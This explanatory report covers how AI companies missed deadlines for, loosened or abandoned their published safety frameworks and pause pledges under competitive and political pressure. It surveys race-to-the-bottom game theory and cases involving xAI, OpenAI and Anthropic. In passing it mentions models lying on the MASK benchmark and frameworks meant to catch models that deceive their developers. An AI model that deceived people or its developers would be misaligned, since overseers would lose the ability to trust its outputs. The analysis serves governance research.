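# How AI developers have missed, weakened or dropped their own safety commitments under competitive pressure

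## What the companies promised and what counts as going back on it

A small group of companies trains the most capable AI models. Since 2023, most of them have published rules for themselves, covering which dangerous abilities they will look for in a new model, what protections they will add if they find one, and when they will stop. No law required them to start doing this. Each company wrote its own rules and can rewrite them, and by 2026 outside reviewers were accusing several of weakening theirs. In July 2026, evaluators for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Whether the charge is fair depends on what the companies originally promised and what they said about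 changing those promises.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of general capability, and its safety framework is its published safety rules. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023; OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, first published that December; and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Much of the idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says a developer should specify what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework of this kind by December 2025. All of them aim to keep risk at an "acceptable" level, but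 METR notes that nobody has agreed what level that is.

### One model, from test to release

Suppose a company has just trained a model called Heron (an invented name), and suppose its framework covers biological weapons, as most do.

The framework names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which specified safeguards are required. In the text METR compared, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Heron's developer has adopted a similar threshold.

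The company runs dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could help cause severe harm. Biologists write questions about the hard steps of the work and grade Heron's answers against those of experts. Novices attempt related tasks with and without Heron's help, and the company measures the difference. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will look harmless if the testers simply ask it for harmful things, but those refusals won't stop someone who steals the model or finds a way around them. Serious testers therefore use a version of Heron that rarely refuses, and give it good tools and prompts to find out the most it can do. METR found a commitment to this kind of testing in seven of the twelve frameworks.

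Then somebody compares the results with the threshold. A few frameworks have numerical cut-offs, but most describe the threshold in words, so people inside the company have to judge whether Heron has reached it. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

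If Heron is past the threshold, the company must have two kinds of safeguards in place. Refusal training, filters and account monitoring stop users from getting the dangerous help. Information security stops outsiders from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In METR's worked example from 2023, a developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and avoid building further models with the same abilities until its security improves.

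A pause pledge is a promise to stop training or releasing a model when the safeguards it requires are not ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists such a pledge among the things any framework should contain. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The wording varies widely. Microsoft promised to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, while Amazon promised only not to deploy. NVIDIA referred to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which leaves open who decides what is necessary, so it would be hard to show that NVIDIA had broken its pledge.

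If all goes well, the company releases Heron with a system card (some companies call it a model card), a report that describes the safety tests and their results. This report is usually outsiders' main evidence that any of the steps above took place.

METR recognized from the start that under this scheme cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones raced ahead, leaving the world no safer, or less safe. Its 2023 proposal therefore allowed for what can be called a competitor clause, which lets a developer change its requirements because of what rivals do. METR set strict conditions for using it. The developer had to believe that the risks from others' continued scaling were unacceptably high, and to have exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It also had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the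 clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. A company that meets these conditions keeps its word, even though it continues scaling that it considers unsafe. A company that cites its rivals when dropping a requirement, but doesn't disclose the danger, does not meet them.

### The promise made in Seoul

Companies had made joint promises before this one. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House eight voluntary commitments, including internal and external security testing before release. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) sets out the commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

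The Seoul commitments went further because they included thresholds and a promise to stop. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, Inflection AI, IBM, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai (China) and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). Four more joined later, bringing the total to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) names the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI among the twenty and reports that eight signatories had failed to publish the framework they had promised.

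The only commitment with a deadline was for each signatory to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text, which then lists eight duties. The companies promise to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how they chose them, and check whether a model has breached them. They will explain how they plan to keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if they fail. They will also keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments, assign people and resources to the work, report publicly on their progress, and explain how outsiders are involved in checking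 them.

In the strongest commitment in the Seoul text, the companies agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds. The text contains no exception for a company whose rivals carry on regardless. A signatory that later makes its own pause depend on what competitors do has therefore added an exception that the text does not state.

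But the Seoul commitments let the companies set the risk thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments, and judge for themselves whether the remaining risk falls below them. The companies may also withhold information from the public where disclosure would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, a limit that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted at the time. The commitments include no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

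Critics can point to a closing note in the Seoul commitments, which says it should be possible to assess whether a company's thresholds have been breached. A framework too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had broken it would fall short of those commitments, even if the company followed it exactly.

### Ways of falling short

Return to Heron, and to the ways its developer might disappoint someone who had taken the promises at face value.

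A company might miss a deadline, for example by publishing its framework six months after the summit. This is the easiest failure to prove, since it only requires comparing the promised date with the actual one, but lateness alone is weak evidence of how dangerous the company's models are.

The company might weaken the text by issuing a new version of the framework before Heron is ready. The new version might raise the threshold, turn a required safeguard into a recommendation, or drop the pause pledge. Heron would then comply with the framework, even though it would have broken the earlier version.

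The company might also leave the text unchanged but read it narrowly. For example, the framework requires a safeguard for models that are dangerous in some field, and Heron is dangerous in that field, but the company says the rule was only ever meant for models that also have another ability. Such a reading will sometimes be right, because frameworks are hard to draft and aren't written like statutes. But the company interpreting the rule also wrote it and profits from the release.

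It might simply ignore the rule. The framework forbids release above a certain score, Heron scores above it, and the company releases Heron.

Finally, the company might shorten or skip a test, which is the hardest change for outsiders to detect. If it gives its testers days when they wanted weeks, or never tests the version it ships, Heron may never appear to cross a threshold, and the rules that depend on crossing one won't apply. The system card may omit the gap or come out late. Whether limited testing breaks the framework depends on how much testing the framework promised, and many promised little.

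The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to and violations of company safety policies, sorts the cases into three groups: evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains these groups with examples. She counts OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex as evasion because it lacked safeguards that, on her reading, the company's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. She counts xAI as ignoring the rules because it set a 50% limit on how often a model may lie on a benchmark called MASK, then a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge falls under changing the rules.

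The division is useful mostly because each group calls for a different remedy. An independent interpreter would help against evasion and enforcement would help against plain disregard, but neither would do much about a company that amends its rules first. The line between evasion and disregard is less firm than the headings suggest, however, and may depend on little more than how plausible the company's excuse is. xAI said the limit was not meant for a model designed for coding, which makes its case look rather like evasion too, although the sentence METR quotes from xAI's framework has no exception for coding models.

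### Is changing the rule breaking the promise?

Changing a commitment does not always count as going back on it. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include terms for revising them, which anyone relying on the frameworks could have read. Under the Seoul text, approaches also "may evolve", provided companies publicly disclose the changes and their reasons.

There are good reasons for such clauses. Testing for catastrophic risk was very new in 2023, and METR itself warned that poor tests might constantly raise false alarms. Microsoft anticipates in its framework that better science may add requirements or make old ones unnecessary. Magic, a small developer of coding models, reserved the right to raise its threshold if public evidence showed that more capable models could spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron's developer learns from a careful laboratory study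 that a high score on its biology questions does not mean a model gives novices real help. Raising the threshold is then the correct response, because keeping it would mean following a rule the company knew to be mistaken.

The developer might instead make the same edit a week before release, with no study, because Heron is about to cross the line. The revised document would be identical in both cases, and the company knows better than anyone else why it made the change. If the right to revise covers the second case as well as the first, a pause pledge loses most of its force, because the company can rewrite it as soon as it would require a pause.

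Rules about how developers revise their commitments can make changes a little easier to track. In 2023 METR asked developers to ensure that changes to a responsible scaling policy (RSP) would not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". Anthropic committed to getting its board's approval for changes, publishing each new version before it took effect and keeping a log of differences. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to record how and why they changed a framework, though not necessarily in public. Even an announced change can be hard to follow. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares versions of frameworks and records whether the developer disclosed each change. In one case, Anthropic dropped its policy's commitment to delete model weights. In the accompanying post, the company announced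 that it was removing hard unilateral commitments as a class but did not mention this one, so the change was perhaps partly disclosed.

Disclosure also doesn't give anyone outside the company a say. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, nobody outside the company had the standing to object, demand a justification or impose consequences.

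It seems best to treat "broke its rules" and "weakened its rules" as separate charges, since a company can do either without the other. A company can also deserve criticism for a revision it was entitled to make, if people had trusted it because of the old version.

### What one would need to show

To judge whether a company's conduct fell short of its written commitments, we need the version in force on the day of release, the release date, and a record of what the company tested and which safeguards it had in place. The first two are usually public. The record mostly comes from the company, because much of the testing stays in-house, Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The clearest findings will therefore concern rules that include a date or a number, and a company that writes vague rules will look better on this measure than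 one that writes precise rules.

Outsiders can judge whether a company has weakened the text of a commitment by comparing the old and new versions, without any help from the company. The overall effect can be hard to judge, because a single revision may loosen a threshold, add a new category of risk and promise more reporting. Reviewers who count only the deletions will find weakening in nearly every revision.

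Whether competition caused a company to go back on a commitment is by far the hardest thing to establish. Useful evidence includes a rule change that coincides with pressure from a rival's release, internal documents, accounts from people who were present when the decision was made, and comparisons with companies that faced the same rivals but kept their commitments. A company's own explanation is weak evidence on its own, because blaming competitors is more flattering than admitting that it could not meet its own standard or no longer wanted to.

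A company can also face several pressures at once. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported that Anthropic said it was loosening its policy because the old one could hinder its ability to compete and was out of step with Washington's anti-regulatory mood. On the day of the announcement, its chief executive was meeting the US defense secretary, who threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless the company rolled back its safeguards. Duffy and Eadicicco thought it unclear whether the two were connected. Commercial rivalry, the political climate and a direct government threat were all present, and it is impossible to tell from the new text alone how much each contributed.

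## Why competition could erode safety promises: the formal models

Theorists were modelling AI races ten years before any company published a safety framework. Their models can show how a company that sincerely wants to avoid disaster might still cut its precautions, and when it would have no reason to. The models reduce a company to a few numbers, so we can't use them to explain why a particular company loosened a particular rule.

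### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions slows the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

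A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it dislikes losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, Heron's developer and one rival, and each knows how capable the other is. Heron's developer is ahead by d. If it takes every precaution, the rival may be able to overtake it by taking fewer. Heron's developer therefore needs to work out how careful it can be before the rival finds it worthwhile to overtake.

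To overtake a leader with safety s, the rival must drop its own safety to just under s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If the rival accepts defeat, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = d/e, which is the leader's safety level in equilibrium, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6. Once enmity is no greater than the lead, the leader can choose total safety. The threat that the rival might build a less careful AI is enough to determine the leader's safety level, even though the rival never builds it.

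In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about teams' capabilities can make disaster more likely. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give disaster probabilities of zero, 33% and 42% respectively. A team expects little benefit from skimping on safety if it doesn't know where it stands, but has a strong reason to do so if it knows its rival is close behind.

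The results only partly support the abstract's general rule that more information means more danger. Disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. But knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

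Adding teams usually raises the risk. With µ and e both at 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80%. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### A newer model with dates and percentages

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how many months three labs would take to get from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. In the model, competing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would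 be about 4%.

The most relevant result for pause pledges is that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit that a rule binding everyone would bring. A company that makes a unilateral pledge therefore sacrifices a good deal for a limited gain in safety.

The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the model's labs would choose the research spending he had assumed. The exercise shows how strong competition would have to be to make labs race that fast, but it can't show that real labs are doing so or that competition is the reason.

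Gan also takes a more favourable view of openness. In his model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. He also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The conflict with the 2013 paper is less direct than it may seem, because Armstrong's teams learn how close their rivals are but can't use their discoveries, while Gan's labs share the discoveries themselves. Publishing a benchmark score is closer to what happens in Armstrong's model than in Gan's.

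### Responsible development as a cooperation problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, examines what would lead companies to cooperate on safety. In its framework, a company "cooperates" by keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level and "defects" by letting it fall below that level. Companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete on everything else.

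In a hypothetical example, two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both develop AI responsibly and 1 if neither does. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both cut corners and get 1 instead of 3.

Now suppose that customers or regulators punish a company that cuts corners alone, so that it gets 2 instead of 4. If p is the probability that the rival will behave responsibly, the expected payoff is 3p for behaving responsibly and 2p + (1 − p) for cutting corners. Behaving responsibly is therefore the better choice for a company that trusts its rival enough to put p above one half. Without the punishment, cutting corners was better even for a company that was certain its rival would behave responsibly.

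Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate: it expects others to cooperate, gains a lot if everyone does, loses little if it cooperates and others defect, gains little if it defects and others cooperate, and suffers badly if everyone defects. Trust can build on itself or unravel, since a company that visibly stops trusting its rivals gives them a reason to stop trusting it. On this view, a published safety framework is useful partly as a signal to competitors, and weakening one could do harm well beyond the company that weakens it.

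Drug companies also want to get to market quickly, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize their failures. AI companies faced much less of this pressure in 2019. The paper also acknowledges that its assumptions may not hold. Being first may not be worth much in AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Companies also compete repeatedly, which gives them more reason to behave well than a single round would.

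### Pledges with penalties attached

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers avoid that cost and move at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner loses everything with probability p.

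If s is 1.5, the outcome depends on where p falls:

- When p is below 33%, the developers as a group do best by taking the risk, and they take it.
- When p is between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by being safe, but unsafe strategies spread anyway.
- When p is above 78%, safe strategies win without any help.

The boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). The group's welfare here includes only the developers' payoffs, so a risk that looks worthwhile for them could still be terrible for everyone else.

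*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), an earlier paper by the same group, studied sanctions and rewards. Punishing all unsafe behaviour can help in the middle range, but it also discourages risks worth taking when p is low, and regulators may not know which range they are in. In the later paper's model, pairs of developers can therefore agree to be safe, and only those who agree and then cheat are punished. A developer who openly declines to sign can take risks without penalty.

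In the model, safety pledges work well if developers who break them are punished effectively. When the danger is low, developers who openly take risks dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, the dominant developers are those who sign the pledge, keep it and punish those who break it. At higher levels of danger, developers who are safe without signing dominate. If punishing a developer for breaking the pledge slows the punisher just as much, some developers survive by signing the pledge and ignoring it. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

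The Seoul commitments carry no penalties, which are mainly what makes agreements effective in this model. They also differ from the agreements that Han and colleagues describe, where the successful signatories act safely only with partners who have also signed and unsafely with everyone else. Real frameworks also contain clauses that take competitors' behavior into account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do is more like the developers in the model who act safely without an agreement, and they prevail only when the danger is high.

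### What people do when they play the game

At least one experiment has used human players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

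A winner could still lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the predictions failed. People facing a 90% ceiling played no more safely than people facing 60%. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, does seem to have played Unsafe more often. (One figure caption has this the wrong way round, judging by the signs of the paper's own statistics.)

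The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis done after those failures. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. But when the researchers used a model that gives each pair its own baseline, the effect shrank and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

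The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. In the fullest regression, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was clear only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and even then it was barely significant (p = 0.048). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients suggest that being ahead, not behind, made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. A safer claim for the paper's title would have been that players respond to what their rivals do.

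The experiment also could not show how people would have behaved without competition, because every player had a rival and the same prize to win. And a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the worry about frontier AI is mostly about harm to other people.

### Two predictions about the frameworks

In *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (July 2024), Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht applied this kind of reasoning to safety frameworks and predicted that companies "can and will easily" discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Their argument relies more on developers' need for funding than on pressure from rivals. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer needs large investors and suppliers of computing power, and those backers won't keep paying for models that the company may decide not to release. A developer that puts safety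 ahead of profit therefore loses its funding and drops out of the race, and those still at the frontier will act like profit-maximizers, whatever their founders intended.

Hermle and Leicht expected companies to drop safety rules that could block a sale. They thought companies would keep paying for safety research that makes a model more predictable or better at following instructions, because it also makes the model a better product. Gallagher treats Anthropic's 2026 withdrawal of its pause pledge as a case of what they predicted.

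The opposing argument, often called the "race to the top", is that being safe is good for business. Askell and colleagues describe the economic incentives for safety, although they doubt that these are strong enough. Customers who care about safety will pay more for a safer product or refuse to buy a dangerous one. An accident damages a company's reputation and may bring lawsuits or burdensome regulation. Employees care too, and staff at technology companies had already objected to how their employers' products were used. If these incentives are strong enough, a company gains by adopting strict rules, and its competitors copy them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists "exportable" among the qualities that risk governance should have, presumably with such copying in mind.

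But customers can only reward safety they can see. A business will notice if a model leaks its data or deletes its files. It can't easily tell whether the developer properly tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons, and if the tests were poor, the victims will mostly be people who aren't customers. The race to the top should therefore work well for reliability but badly for the severe risks that safety frameworks are meant to cover, unless regulators or staff apply the pressure that customers don't.

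### What would count as evidence

Much of what has happened fits more than one of these views. The dozen published frameworks look like a sign that good practice is spreading, but Hermle and Leicht expected profit-maximizers to publish frameworks too, because doing so can reduce the pressure on governments to regulate.

The timing of changes to safety rules can help show which explanation is right. If the 2013 race model is right, we would expect a leader to loosen its rules when a rival closes the gap and to be able to keep them when it is well ahead. Hermle and Leicht's argument implies that the size of the lead matters less than whether a rule is about to block a valuable release. If the problem is a lack of trust between companies, they should weaken their rules soon after a competitor visibly weakens its own, and should be willing to accept limits that bind everyone. Han's model implies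 that companies should keep promises that carry a penalty more often than equally inconvenient promises that don't.

Evidence of a race to the top would include a company losing customers or staff after weakening its rules, or competitors adopting a strict rule that a rival had introduced. The strongest evidence against Hermle and Leicht's claim would be a company giving up real revenue for safety, so the pauses of 2026 bear directly on it. The reason for a pause also matters, because a company that stops to avoid a lawsuit is still protecting its profits.

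None of these models can show what happened inside a real company. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Google, or how much a month of dangerous-capability tests slows a developer down. The 2013 model assumes that safety precautions slow development, which is doubtful for precautions that also improve the product. Each model treats a company as a single decision-maker, although the people who write a safety framework and the people who want to ship the model may disagree about many things.

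Askell and colleagues point out that a developer might also underinvest in safety because it failed to foresee the consequences, and that rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping an agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped a test because it misjudged the danger or because it wanted to beat a competitor.

The models also don't let developers rewrite a pledge, which is the option companies have used most openly. In Han's model, developers can keep a pledge, break it or refuse to sign it.

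## Missed dates and unmet pledges

Every company that had signed the Seoul commitments was supposed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Sixteen of them had known about the deadline for almost nine months. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that the UK government had just added the other four signatories, NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, so the original sixteen are the fairer test of whether companies met the deadline.

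METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that seems to date from the weeks after the deadline, shows where each company stood.

| | Original sixteen | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| Published a draft | xAI | |
| Published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | |
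| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax, NVIDIA |

Nine of the sixteen companies had a finished framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind had published its first version a few days before the Seoul summit, so at most six companies finished a framework because they had promised to.

The Midas Project (2025) graded the same sixteen companies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and came to a harsher result, because it checked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Ten had not. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The tracker credited many of the policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing risks that safety researchers take seriously, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.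 But it found all the risk thresholds vague, even those of companies that had published on time.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, splits the tracker's ten failures into four companies that had partly complied and six that had fallen short. The six are probably the companies from the original sixteen that had no framework for severe risks on METR's list, which were IBM, Samsung and the four that had published nothing. The other four would then be companies whose documents left something out. They probably include Meta, which had published a framework but which the Midas Project still named among the ten.

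The letter grades are one campaigning group's opinion of what a good framework contains. The count of missing documents is much more reliable because anyone can check it.

### xAI's three months

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the best-documented case of lateness because it missed two deadlines, one of which it had set for itself.

On 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened, xAI (2025) issued a "Risk Management Framework (Draft)" and said it planned to release an updated version "within three months". The draft had "X%" and some suggested figures in place of actual thresholds, which the company said it would set later. xAI also expected the framework to apply only to future models "not currently in development". That excluded Grok 3, which xAI released a week later, and every other model the company had built or was building.

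In the text that AGORA reproduces, the Seoul signatories promise to publish a framework to "demonstrate how they have achieved" the commitments. xAI's draft covers no existing model, so it can't demonstrate that xAI has achieved any of them. The draft is only a plan to write a framework and should not count as meeting the Seoul deadline.

A second copy of the draft, dated 20 February, repeats xAI's promise of an update within three months. The update was therefore due on 10 May or, counting from that copy, 20 May. The Midas Project used the earlier date, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the miss on 14 May. xAI missed both dates and had still not published a new version by the end of July. That month it released its next major model, Grok 4, without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety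 reports*.

xAI dated the full version 20 August 2025. That was 102 days after the earlier of its own two possible due dates and 191 days after the Paris summit opened. Gallagher describes it as six months past xAI's "self-imposed deadline for the Seoul Commitments", which runs the two deadlines together. xAI was about six months late by the date it had agreed with governments and about three months late by the date it had chosen itself.

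xAI doesn't seem to have used the extra time to make the framework stricter. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that xAI never put the draft into practice and dropped its suggested test-score thresholds from the final version. The final version did contain two limits of its own. The post also says that xAI had only a few safety staff. If so, understaffing may explain part of the delay, although xAI decides how many safety staff to hire.

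xAI was punctual when a law set the date. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI had a new version, which it said complied with the law, dated 30 December 2025. Another version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026. This fits Han and colleagues' model, in which penalties make pledges work, but it is a single company, and revising a framework in December was easier than writing one from scratch in February.

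### From late to never

NVIDIA was the only new company among the twelve in METR's December 2025 count, and METR was already linking to its framework in March 2025, within two months of NVIDIA's signing. The only other change was that xAI had replaced its draft. Any signatory without a published framework at the end of March 2025 still had none nine months later, so most of the companies that missed the deadline had yet to publish one at all.

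The other eight of the twenty signatories are 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Samsung is based in South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, and Mistral is based in France, which hosted the Paris one.

All three Chinese signatories are among the eight, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* warns against seeing the failure as specifically Chinese, since the other five are from elsewhere. Its account of Chinese regulation suggests why the Chinese companies might not have complied. Regulators in China require developers of public-facing generative AI to pass a security assessment before release, though the rules mainly concern content and ordinary security, not catastrophe. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies also signed a separate set of domestic commitments, which include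 safety assessments before release. A Chinese developer may therefore feel that it has satisfied the authorities that matter to it without writing the document it promised in Seoul.

The industry as a whole, if not every company, was able to meet these commitments. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, published a detailed framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can trigger limits on development or release. But a Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluations.

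The paper on China, which appeared at an academic conference in June 2026, still used the figure of eight from METR's December 2025 count. The eight included Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) later ranked Mistral last of the companies it graded and gave failing grades to Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. Of these three, xAI signed the Seoul commitments and published late, Mistral signed but had published nothing by the end of 2025, and DeepSeek never signed.

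Mistral's position is also less clear than its absence from METR's list suggests. It has signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires a framework but doesn't always require the company to publish it in full. An unpublished framework might satisfy the European regulator, but it would not meet the Seoul commitments, whose purpose was to let outsiders read what each company had promised.

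### OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's three days

Writing a framework takes a few people a few months. Some companies have made promises that take much more computing power or technical staff time to keep.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more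 chips.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already replied to Leike in public. He agreed that the company had a lot more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing it. His reply included no figure for the computing power the team had received.

The pledge gave a percentage and a period, but OpenAI never said how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, so outsiders couldn't work out what 20% of it was. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread that amount over the four years, so it could have provided a quarter each year or very little until the end. The four years end in July 2027, so on the most literal reading OpenAI could still keep its promise, even without the team it had created to do the work.

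That reading is hard to accept as a defence. OpenAI presented the figure as a sign of how seriously it took the problem, and people considering a job on the team would reasonably have expected to get the computing power while they worked there. The pledge also became easier to keep over time, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company has bought far more since then. If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI still fell short of it.

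Competition is a more plausible cause here than it is for a late document. A chip running safety experiments can't train the next model or serve customers at the same time, and in 2023 and 2024 AI companies couldn't get as many chips as they wanted. Refusing the team's requests freed capacity for products. But the evidence that the company refused them for this reason comes from people on one side of an internal dispute, most of them anonymous. Even a company with no rivals would have had to choose between safety research and its customers.

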